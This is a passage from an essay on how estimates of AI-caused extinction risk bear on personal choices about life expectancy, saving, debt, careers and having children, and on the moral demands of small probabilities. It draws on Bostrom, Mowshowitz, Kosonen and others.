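An American man of 27 or woman of 32 has roughly 50 years left to live on average. If a 10% risk of extinction is spread evenly over the next ten years, extinction would come after five years on average and such a person would lose 45 years, so their expected loss is 10% of 45, or 4.5 years. If the risk is 5% over 30 years, extinction would come after 15 years on average, and the expected loss is 5% of 35, or 1.75 years. A 50% risk over ten years gives an expected loss of about 22 years. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives about three weeks, since much of that risk falls after the person would have died anyway.

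A loss of 4.5 years is close to the gap in life expectancy between American men and women at 27, which is 4.7 years. Few men of that age see this gap as a terrible threat. But the two losses are distributed differently. The 4.5 years lost to extinction is an average of a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing about 45 years.

Older people lose less life expectancy to the risk. A man of 77 has about ten years left, so the 10% risk reduces his life expectancy by six months. That is 5% of his remaining life, compared with 9% for the person who has 50 years ahead.

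### What the comparison leaves out

The yearly risk is unlikely to be constant. Hubinger considers the risk from current systems low, so his figure for the decade can't mean a 1.05% chance of extinction in the next twelve months. If the whole 10% fell in 2033, the risk that year would be about the ordinary death rate of a man of 86. Someone with 50 years ahead would lose 4.3 expected years, compared with 4.5 under a constant risk, so expected years lost is a better summary than the yearly rate for a person who is unsure when the danger will come.

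Extending a constant hazard beyond the original period is even less reliable. At 1.05% a year, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be 54%, but someone who says "10% within a decade" need not believe that. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) separates the one-off danger of the transition to superintelligence from background dangers that accumulate each year. If most of the AI risk comes from the transition, the hazard could fall sharply once people had survived it. If people survived until 2036 because nobody had built superintelligence, that danger would still lie ahead.

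The Social Security Administration bases its figures on recorded deaths, while the 1.05% for AI comes from one person's judgement. Using the superforecasters' estimate instead would give a yearly rate more than 200 times lower, so the choice of estimate affects the result far more than any refinement of the formula.

The most important difference between extinction and ordinary risks of death is that extinction kills everyone at once. If the deaths of a 40-year-old woman and her ten-year-old daughter were unrelated, the chance of both dying in the same year would be about one in six million at ordinary death rates. With a 1.05% annual risk of extinction, it is about one in 95. Extinction would also destroy what people expect to outlast them, such as their families or their work. Most people would therefore have good reason to consider a micromort from extinction much worse than a micromort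 from driving, even though both are equally likely to kill them.

### The chance of a longer life

An account of how AI might affect someone's lifespan should also include the chance that AI will extend it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the danger widely known, now argues that this chance could justify accepting a large risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

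His simplest model considers only people now alive and offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, typical of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. A person whose risk never rose above that level would live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching increases average life expectancy if:

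(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. The arithmetic is correct, although the result sounds absurd, and the cut-off is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the cut-off would be 33% if success extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to only 60. Someone who puts the risk of failure at 10% would break even if success added about four and a half years.

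The model also assumes that a successful superintelligence is certain to deliver the longer lives. If the chance of this were only 1%, and lifespans otherwise stayed as they are, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the calculation would still favour launching at any extinction risk below 25%. A 1% chance of living 1,400 years can outweigh a one-in-four chance of immediate death only if the thousandth year of life counts as much as the coming one. Bostrom accepts that many people don't value years this way, and notes that few would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double the time they had left.

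The cut-off also depends on age. If success adds 20 years, an American man of 80, who has 8.5 years left on average, gains expected life at any extinction risk below 70%. For a woman of 20, with about 62 years left, the cut-off is 24%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should usually prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

### When to launch

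Most of Bostrom's paper concerns timing. Safety research can make launching AI less risky, but people keep dying during the wait. An average remaining life of 40 years corresponds to an annual risk of death of 1/40, or 2.5%, which Bostrom compares with the yearly fall in AI risk.

Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points, to 18%. But 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the delay also lowers a person's chance of survival by about two points. In the model, the best delay is therefore only eight months. It rises to about nine years if the starting risk is 50% and safety work progresses at the same rate, and falls to zero if the starting risk is 10%.

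The recommendations can swing widely when the assumptions change. Consider a 50% risk that safety work reduces by only 1% a year:

- If every year of life counts equally, the model recommends an immediate launch.
- If people discount the future by 3% a year, it recommends waiting 29 years.
- If life after the launch is also twice as good, it recommends launching immediately again.
- If extra years are also worth less to people who already expect many, it recommends waiting about four years.

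Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In more elaborate versions of the model, he assumes safety research will advance fastest once researchers can study a finished system. In these versions, the best course is often to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

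### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The paper leaves out people not yet born, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that future generations matter. Including them could reverse the result, since extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay of a few decades might do them little harm. Binder considered what risk it would be rational for humanity to accept and was surprised that the answer could easily be a few per cent, which is still a large risk but far below 97%. Binder also warned that selfish actors who wanted to survive would accept a higher risk.

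In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom defends working out what one moral view implies before combining it with others. He doesn't claim that only existing people matter, though he notes that governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive has a happy life. This seems right, so even a calculation restricted to existing people should include their wish for humanity to continue.

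Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection there. He said that the model counts only the length and quality of existing people's lives, although those people also want their children to be happy, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children is a reason to wait and concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, and in the paper he suggests that the two might roughly cancel out. They may do so when choosing a launch date, but that doesn't help someone decide how bad it would be for their whole family to die together.

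Nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

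Other readers challenged the list of possible outcomes. AI might leave many people alive in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death and would lower the acceptable risk. Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, so people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, and he models one version of this, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

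These objections matter less to someone who only wants to estimate their own lifespan, because they can weigh the risk of extinction against the chance that AI extends their life. For someone with 50 years ahead, a 10% extinction risk over the next decade reduces life expectancy by 4.5 years. If they also think there is a 20% chance that AI will give them an extra 25 years, they gain five expected years, for a net gain of half a year. If they instead expect a 50% chance of two extra years, they gain only one, for a net loss of 3.5. Parents can do the same calculation for their children. A ten-year-old girl would lose about 6.7 expected years to the same extinction risk, but she also has more years in which a medical breakthrough could arrive.

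## Deciding about savings, debt, work and children

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety how likely they thought a catastrophe was and what they were doing with their own money. Mint summarised their answers, and the Greek newspaper Ημέρα gave more of their reasons in *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη* ("Pension or Apocalypse", 2026).

| Person | Estimate | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
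| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% for extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Pays as much as he can into his retirement accounts |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% for catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Plans for retirement much as he otherwise would |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% for extinction, potentially within five years | Spends no time on retirement planning; chose not to have children |
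| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% for extinction within ten years | Stopped contributing about ten years ago |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% for catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Thinks extinction possible but gave no figure | Has not changed his plans |

Yampolskiy and Mowshowitz gave the highest estimates, yet both save, while Soares and Krueger gave lower estimates and don't save. Different time horizons explain some of this. Yampolskiy's estimate covers a century and Mowshowitz's covers a lifetime, but Soares and Krueger both think extinction is more likely than not and could come within a decade.

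Soares's case drew the most attention. Gioino (2026) reported on it in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. A 401(k) is a tax-favoured retirement account that many American employers offer. However, Soares and Yudkowsky say in *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?* that whether they save for retirement isn't very informative in their case, because they have enough money to retire tomorrow, even if the world lasts into their old age.

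Business Insider warned that the six don't necessarily represent the field and that their finances shouldn't be taken as advice. In January, seven experts on AI and personal finance had told the publication that people should keep saving even if AI transforms the economy.

### How much less to save

A simple model shows how much a risk of extinction should reduce saving. Suppose someone has a fixed sum to divide between now and retirement, will have no other income later, and has a probability s of living to spend what they save. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. If x is the share saved, the person should choose x to maximise:

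ln(1 − x) + s ln(x)

The first term is the satisfaction from spending now. The second is the satisfaction from spending later, multiplied by the chance of being alive. At the best value of x, saving one more dollar costs as much satisfaction today as it can be expected to bring later, so 1/(1 − x) = s/x. Rearranging gives:

x = s / (1 + s)

The interest rate doesn't affect the answer. A higher return makes saving more rewarding but also means a person needs to save less, and the two effects cancel when satisfaction grows with the logarithm of spending.

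The last column of the table below is for someone who fears poverty more. For this person, doubling their spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to an eighth instead of a half. If savings earn no interest, the share they save is s^(1/3) / (1 + s^(1/3)).

| Chance of living to spend the money | Share saved | Share saved by the more cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 49% |
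| 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |

A 10% risk of extinction makes little difference to how much a person would save. Someone who would otherwise save $1,000 a month would save about $950. A young American worker's ordinary risk of dying before retirement is already higher than 10%, and few people see that as a reason to go without a pension.

Yampolskiy told Business Insider that a 99.9% chance of extinction still leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and that he would prefer not to be poor if he survives. In the model, a survivor with no savings and no income would be infinitely badly off, so Yampolskiy is right to save something. But at s = 0.001 he should save only a thousandth of his money. The person who would otherwise save $1,000 a month would save $2. Even the more cautious person would save only 9%, so Yampolskiy's reason doesn't justify paying in the maximum.

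Yampolskiy's behaviour is easier to defend if the risk is spread over the century. If the annual risk is constant, a 99.9% risk over 100 years leaves about a 25% chance of surviving the next 20. Someone 20 years from retirement should then save 20%, or 39% if they are more cautious. Ημέρα also describes Yampolskiy as comfortably off and uninterested in luxuries, so he may not miss the money much.

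If all the danger came before Mowshowitz retired, his 70% estimate would leave him a 30% chance of survival. By the formula, he should then save 23%, or 40% if he is like the more cautious person. Only the 40% figure resembles planning "much as he otherwise would". For Soares, the answer depends on the risk after the next ten years. He should save 33% if the risk is 50% in that decade and zero afterwards, but 11% if it stays at 50% per decade for 30 years.

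### Job loss and abundance

Gleave's 15% estimate would by itself be a reason to save slightly less, but he saves more because he thinks superintelligent AI could eliminate jobs and leave him without an income. Soares told The Atlantic that jobs are not his main worry. Mint's *'I don't save for retirement now'* quotes his joke that if AI kills everyone, people will be fully employed until just before it happens.

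The model can include later income. Suppose a person has $100,000 now and expects to earn another $50,000 in the later period. If they are sure to survive, they should save $25,000. A 10% risk of extinction lowers this to about $21,000. Now add a 20% chance that they survive but lose the later income to AI. The best amount to save rises to about $32,000, more than if there were no danger from AI, because the risk of losing income raises saving by more than the risk of extinction lowers it.

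The prospect of abundance has the opposite effect. Elon Musk has said that AI and robots will produce so much that saving for retirement will be pointless. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* contrasts this prediction with Soares's reason for not saving. If Musk is right, savings will be as useless as they would be after extinction. Someone with no later income who gives extinction a 10% chance and abundance a 20% chance should save 41%, because there is only a 70% chance that their savings will matter.

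According to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, the pension researcher Olivia Mitchell objected that greater wealth from AI hardly guarantees that everyone will get a share of it. A person who stops saving because they expect abundance is relying on governments or companies to distribute the wealth.

People may compete to accumulate wealth before AI transforms the economy. In a model by Maresca (2025), households that expect this transformation accept lower returns to build up wealth beforehand. This makes sense if owners of capital will receive most of what AI produces once human labour has lost its value.

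Gleave has invested with this possibility in mind. About half his portfolio is in broad global stock indices. He also has large holdings in companies that supply AI developers, including CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, and the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix. If AI disappoints, he expects to lose money on these shares but to have many years of work to earn it back. If he loses his job to AI, the shares will probably have done well.

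Others have moral objections to such investments. Yampolskiy avoids investing directly in the laboratories that build advanced AI. Mowshowitz advised against buying shares in any AI company that might be short of funds, because more money would speed up the technology he fears. He made an exception for most of the largest technology companies, which have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they can spend.

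### What whole populations do

If people act on a fear of extinction, a whole country's saving might change. In a 1986 study, the American economist Joel Slemrod looked for this effect by comparing saving in the United States during the Cold War with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves towards midnight when it thinks the danger has grown. Americans tended to save less when the clock was closer to midnight. He later compared rich countries and found less saving where more people told pollsters that they expected a world war. With the political scientist Bruce Russett, he found a similar pattern among individual Americans.

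Each of these results could have another explanation. The clock moves rarely, so its moves may happen to coincide with changes in inflation or taxes, and it reflects the views of experts, not savers. Countries differ in their pensions as well as in their fear of war, and gloomy people may both expect war and neglect their savings. Slemrod's case is stronger because three kinds of evidence with different weaknesses agree. But nuclear war is an imperfect comparison for extinction, since it could leave survivors whose savings were worthless.

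Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply the same reasoning to interest rates. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and people who expect AI to make them rich don't need to. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. The textbook version of this relationship is:

r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, h is the annual risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of spending, and γ is how quickly extra spending loses its value, which equals 1 in the logarithmic case. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years should add about one percentage point to interest rates. If growth rose from 2% to 30% a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define the good outcome, interest rates would rise by 28 points when γ is 1.

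Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the part of their argument that links real interest rates to growth. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They found similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. In an earlier version of the argument on a web forum, they pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong.

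Much of the debate since then has been about whether AI would raise interest rates. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at US government bond yields around the dates in 2023 and 2024 when five leading laboratories released major models. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days, whereas they should have risen if each release made investors expect transformative AI sooner. On a simple model, the fall means investors came to expect slower growth, or lowered their annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.13 percentage points, or some of each. There were only 15 releases, and other news could have moved yields.

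Andrews and Farboodi also show that we can't tell from bond prices whether investors expect "doom" or "bliss", their name for growth so fast that it ends scarcity. In both cases future money has no value, as in the example with Musk's prediction. So even a sharp rise in interest rates would not show that investors feared extinction.

In Maresca's 2025 model, expectations of AI pushed interest rates up. He has since published a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls close to zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Two reasonable sets of assumptions can therefore give opposite results, which makes bond yields a poor guide to what investors expect from AI.

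Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth provides. If it only makes today's goods more plentiful, people have a reason to spend now. But if AI might lead to an expensive treatment that adds decades to life, people have a reason to save for it.

Even if the original argument is right, interest rates can only reveal large risks. The superforecasters' 0.38% risk by 2100 would raise interest rates by 0.005 percentage points, and a 5% risk over 30 years would raise them by 0.17. Nobody could pick out changes that small from everything else that affects bonds. Low interest rates are some evidence that investors don't expect AI to transform or end the world soon, but an individual can't use them to tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%.

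### Debt and retirement accounts

Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) advises against borrowing heavily on the chance that the world will end before the loan falls due, though it makes an exception for mortgages. Someone who intends to repay a loan in 2033 if the world is still there has to start preparing now, so they can't spend much more than they could without the loan.

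Soares and Yudkowsky give a more practical reason. They say no bank would make them a thirty-year loan if they explained that they expected to die before repaying it, and they aren't willing to lie about their plans.

A high estimate of extinction risk is a financial reason to borrow. If the borrower repays everything at the end of the term, the risk lowers the effective interest rate by roughly the annual probability of extinction. For someone who puts the risk at 10% over ten years, a 6% loan costs about as much as a 5% loan would without the risk. For someone who puts it at 50% over the same period, the annual probability is about 7%, so the effective rate on that loan is below zero.

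But this calculation treats a dollar repaid as equal to a dollar borrowed. If someone survives but loses their job to AI, the repayments would hurt them much more than the borrowed money had helped. Borrowing also makes sense only if extinction comes before the loan is due. Mowshowitz considered Yudkowsky's view in 2023 that superhuman AI seemed inevitable by 2050 and would almost certainly kill everyone. He thought even that view was too vague about dates to justify much debt, because the loan might well come due first.

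Mowshowitz makes an exception for mortgages because they are long loans at comparatively low interest, with tax advantages in the United States. He is less sure about buying a house, which ties up money and keeps the owner in one place.

People also disagree about locking savings away. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace in *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he wasn't paying into his 401(k), because in a catastrophe he would want money he could reach. Mowshowitz thinks such accounts are accessible enough, since an American can empty one in about a week by paying the tax due and a 10% penalty, and after some years the tax advantages are worth more than the penalty. A reply to the web forum post *No one in my org puts money in their pension* adds that American law protects up to about $1.5 million in these accounts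 from creditors in a bankruptcy.

Mowshowitz's argument is stronger under these rules, since even a person who expects to need the money early may be no worse off for using the account. Hendrycks's choice would make more sense in a country where people cannot withdraw their pensions before a fixed age.

### Work

Soares left the technology industry in 2014 to work on AI risk for a third of his previous salary. Krueger says he also gave up enormous financial incentives. Saving or borrowing changes only how well a person is prepared for a catastrophe, but changing careers might make the catastrophe less likely. Mowshowitz therefore thinks people need much less certainty to work on the problem than to gamble their finances on it. He also warns that people who go into AI to make it safer usually end up making it more powerful.

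Most people's jobs don't affect the risk. Mowshowitz advises these people to take AI into account when they next choose a career, but not to leave a good job yet. He says nobody knows when AI will replace which job, and that earlier predictions about this now look wrong. He also recommends staying healthy, keeping plans flexible and learning to use AI well.

Joshua Clymer was studying mathematics and computer science at Columbia University when he took a year off, part of which he spent at the Center for AI Safety. He told Marketplace in 2023 that he didn't expect to return. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, so two more years of study seemed a waste, and he wanted to help prevent a catastrophe while he could.

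The risk of extinction alone is rarely a good reason to leave university. Suppose a degree will raise someone's pay for 40 years, and there is a 10% risk of extinction spread evenly over the next ten. If extinction happens, the person loses about 35 years of the extra pay on average, so the degree is worth about 9% less. Few degrees are so marginal that this would change the decision. Clymer had a stronger case for leaving because he also expected mass job losses and had urgent work to go to. A student who leaves only because the future looks bleak gives up the degree and gains little.

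### Children

Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years of working on safety there. He wrote that when he thought about where to raise a future family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would last that long (Windows Central, *OpenAI safety researcher announces their departure over safety concerns*). Facing the same question, Krueger has chosen not to have children.

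Mowshowitz advises people to have children. He would rather exist for a while than never exist, and he thinks children make life better even if the world then ends. He also thinks they give their parents hope and something to protect. He accepts that children take up time, but he doubts that they reduce creative work much, since people can only do so much of it in a day. He would hesitate to give this advice only to the very few people who are unusually well placed to reduce the danger.

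One forum writer argues that AI should change life plans very little, and compares the risk with other dangers that parents accept. The writer puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a century at about 2%. Americans have a lifetime risk of roughly 1% of dying in a car crash, 1.5% of dying from an opioid overdose and 14% of dying from cancer. Parents worry about these dangers but don't usually decide against having a child because of them.

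This argument's weakness is that it relies on a low estimate. The writer took another person's estimate of 10% and divided it by about five because long-range predictions often fail. A reader replied that the post's title had promised advice for people who think the risk is larger, but the post showed only that a small risk needn't change much.

Having children still looks reasonable at a 10% risk of extinction. If that risk is spread over the next ten years, a child born today who would otherwise live to 80 has a life expectancy of about 72 years, roughly that of Americans in the mid-1970s. Few people now think parents in the 1970s were wrong to have children.

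If the chance of extinction within five years is 50%, a child born today has a life expectancy of about 41. The gamble is worse than that average suggests, because the child has an even chance of dying before the age of five. Parents before modern medicine faced similar odds of losing a child young, but few of them could choose not to have children. Someone who shares Krueger's estimate could reasonably decide not to have children.

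People with lower estimates may also be drawn to the case against having children. A person who accepts a 10% risk for themselves may not want to impose it on a child who can't agree to it. Mowshowitz's reply depends on a short, happy life being better for the child than no life at all, and philosophers disagree about that. Some people would also find the danger much harder to bear once they had a child.

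Whether to wait before having children also depends on age. A couple aged 28 can wait five years to see whether the danger grows, but at 40, waiting probably means deciding against children. Someone who stays childless because of AI and is still alive in 2060 will have missed out on parenthood and be too old to change that.

People who already have children face smaller versions of the same choice. Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, were taking an extra, very expensive holiday when they spoke to Marketplace in 2023. They could afford it partly because they weren't saving for their children's college. If they are right about AI, they have avoided tying up money needlessly, but if they are wrong, much of the cost will fall on their children, who had no say. Saving is safer, because parents who turn out not to need the money for college can spend it on something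 else.

Mowshowitz says he wouldn't hide the risk from his own children, just as he wouldn't hide the risk of nuclear war. But he sees no use in stressing to a child that they may not grow up.

### Whether conduct shows belief

Critics often say that people who claim to expect AI to kill everyone can't really believe it, because they would live very differently if they did. This is a reasonable test for people who say that the world is definitely about to end, whom Mowshowitz distinguishes from people who say that it might end at some unknown time. For the second group, most ordinary behaviour still makes sense.

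In the saving model, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should save 47% of their money instead of 50%. An observer couldn't detect that difference, because income and temperament affect people's saving far more. Suppose 75% of people who reject the risk pay into a pension, compared with 70% of those who put it at 10%. If an observer thinks a stranger is equally likely to belong to either group, learning that the stranger has a pension should lower the observer's probability that the stranger puts the risk at 10% from 50% to 48%.

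People's behavior is better evidence of their beliefs when those beliefs are extreme. If someone gave a 99% chance of extinction within two years and still took out a thirty-year savings plan, there would be good reason to suspect that they didn't mean the number. But they might be saving out of habit, to reassure their family or to get a contribution from their employer.

Failing to save also doesn't show much about a person's view of AI. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that some people value the present much more than the future, or are bad at saving. Mowshowitz repeats a story that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to use them. If the story is true, it is good evidence that they were sincere, although the war they feared didn't happen.

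A choice is better evidence of belief when it requires a sacrifice, especially if the person would have little other reason to make it. Soares's pay cut is much better evidence of what he believes than his unused 401(k), because he gave up two-thirds of his salary but doesn't need the pension. *You can't really bet on doom* similarly argues that someone who thinks survival depends on stopping AI should put a lot of time and money into stopping it. It finds that many prominent pessimists seem to do so, but notes that the visible ones are not a random sample.

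Expecting people who worry about AI to prove it through dramatic behaviour can do harm if they try to comply. Mowshowitz says that one really bad reason to burn your bridges is to please people who ask why you haven't. He also warns against concluding that a danger can be ignored because nobody will stake their life on it. People can want protection against a danger even if they wouldn't bet heavily that it will happen.

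A bet seems to test a person's beliefs more clearly than the way they live. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought the danger was absurdly exaggerated, made a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan had to pay first for the bet to be serious, because Yudkowsky could not collect winnings after the end of the world.

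In effect, Yudkowsky took out a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation that he doesn't have to repay if everyone is dead. We can't infer a single probability from the terms, because it depends on what he could otherwise have earned on the money. At 2% a year above inflation, $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030, and the bet was worth taking only if he put the chance of the world ending by then above 35%. At 5%, he needed to put it above only about 6%. With $100 at stake, he might also have accepted for fun or publicity.

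By betting, both men attached a date and some money to their disagreement, but the result can't show whose reasoning was better. If the world is still there in 2030, Caplan will win, and that will count against anyone who gave a high probability of extinction before then. It will barely count against someone who puts the risk at 10% by 2036, who would probably expect most of the danger to come after 2030, and not at all against someone who expects the danger to begin in 2040.

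## How much a small chance of extinction asks of one person

Anyone who accepts a chance of extinction faces a moral question about how much they ought to do to prevent it, as well as questions that are mostly about prudence, such as whether to keep paying into a pension. The most demanding answer to the moral question uses expected value. A 1% chance that eight billion people will die comes to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. Few people would think it decent to go on holiday if they could be stopping a war of that size. On this argument, everyone who accepts even a 1% chance should drop everything and work on preventing extinction.

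It is reasonable to multiply a small probability by the number of lives at stake. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen compares a charity that is certain to save one person with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but it saves ten people in expectation. A donor who faced this choice hundreds of times would almost certainly save more people by choosing the second charity each time. An outcome is therefore not safe to ignore just because it has a 99% chance of not happening.

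It is a mistake to infer one person's duty from the figure of 80 million. That figure measures the whole problem, and a person's duty depends on how much of it they can do something about. About 62 million people die every year from all causes, and hardly anyone concludes that everybody must retrain as a doctor. AI is also not the only danger of this size. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Kosonen cites in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, gives engineered pandemics a one-in-30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. If a 1% danger could oblige someone to devote their whole life to reducing it, so could engineered pandemics, and that person would need to know where their efforts would do more good.

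### What one person can change

With eight billion people alive, a person who lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation. Few people ever save eight lives, so this is a serious reason to act, but it is the same in kind and size as the reasons for giving to charity.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, assumes that $10,000 spent on malaria nets saves about 2.5 lives, and that the same sum spent on AI safety lowers the probability of extinction by one in 10 billion. That reduction saves 0.8 expected lives among people now alive, about a third of what the nets save. The two gifts would save the same expected number of lives if the AI safety money lowered the probability by one in 3.2 billion. Nobody can estimate a donation's effect on the risk of extinction to within a factor of three, so these figures can't show which gift is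 better. They suggest that AI safety isn't far better than malaria nets for a donor who counts only people now alive.

Counting future people changes the result. On Kosonen's figures, the AI donation saves more lives than the nets if a catastrophe would prevent more than 25 billion future lives, which requires an expected lifespan for humanity of only about 265 years. This is the usual argument for longtermism, the view that the most important effects of our actions are those on the far future. Many people reject its premise that a person never coming into existence is a loss to someone or to the world.

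The size of the risk also matters, because cutting a large risk by a given share prevents more deaths than cutting a small one by the same share. The table gives the expected number of lives saved, among people alive today, for three invented levels of influence.

| Probability of extinction | Person removes a billionth of the risk | A ten-millionth | A hundred-thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.8 | 80 |
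| 1% | 0.08 | 8 | 800 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 80 | 8,000 |

Moving down one row multiplies the expected number of lives saved by ten, and moving across one column multiplies it by 100. A person's position can therefore matter more than which survey of experts they believe. Someone in the middle of the table saves eight lives in expectation, about as many as they could save by donating $32,000 for malaria nets.

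Some people have much more influence than that. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute to strengthen the field's theoretical foundations. Gowers, who sits on its advisory panel, points out that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. If a thousand of them deserved equal credit, each would have saved about 8,000. No one knows whether mathematicians can achieve anything like this, and Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more. If he is right, the officials who could negotiate such a treaty and the executives who could agree to it have more influence than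 he does.

Kosonen notes that people who work on reducing the risk themselves, or who give away very large sums, may have a noticeable effect on it. Her example in 2022 was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had set out to make as much money as he could to give away. The exchange collapsed four months after she submitted her thesis, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Believing that one's work could affect billions of lives doesn't make an ordinary wrong acceptable, and it gives a person strong motives to overestimate their own importance.

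Someone who tries to reduce the risk may also increase it. Suppose a job in AI has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is 1,600 lives, compared with 8,000 if the job were certain to lower the probability. If the two chances were equal, the expected benefit would be zero, however large the danger.

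### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a tiny change in probability by an enormous stake can also lead to absurd conclusions. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a little money. He is almost certainly lying. But if you give him even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of telling the truth, the offer is worth a thousand happy days in expectation, and he can promise more if you still refuse.

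Kosonen retells the philosopher Balfour's version about extinction, which takes the demand to drop everything literally. A man in a pub claims that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly disease. He says the brewery that makes his favourite ale is also developing the vaccine and needs £2 for its electricity bill, so you can save humanity by buying him a pint. He adds that you will face the same choice in every waking moment, because each thing you do might make extinction slightly more or less likely, so you must maintain "constant vigilance".

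A partial answer is that the £2 would do more good at an organisation that works on extinction risk. That gives you a reason not to give it to the man in the pub, but you would still have to ask, every time you bought yourself a drink, whether humanity needed the money more.

Some philosophers respond that people should ignore very small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton argues that anyone who always maximises expected value can end up poor and close to death for no good reason. He has in mind cases like Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 for two, $8 for three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the game's expected value, so the expected value is infinite, even though half of all players win only $2. Monton would treat the tiniest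 probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. Nicholas J. J. Smith holds the weaker view that people may do this but don't have to.

Their proposal needs a cut-off, and Kosonen lists three:

- The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignored.
- The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, based on a difference between the daily death rates of men of 37 and men of 47 that he thought would worry nobody.
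- Monton's own cut-off is about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row. He thinks other people may reasonably choose a different one.

A 1% risk is 100 times Buffon's cut-off and 20 trillion times Monton's. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's. Among the well-known estimates, only LeCun's "below 0.01%" falls under any of the three cut-offs. Anyone whose estimate is between 1% and 10% therefore needs a reason other than the small chance to dismiss the danger, such as having little influence over it.

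### Trouble with cut-offs

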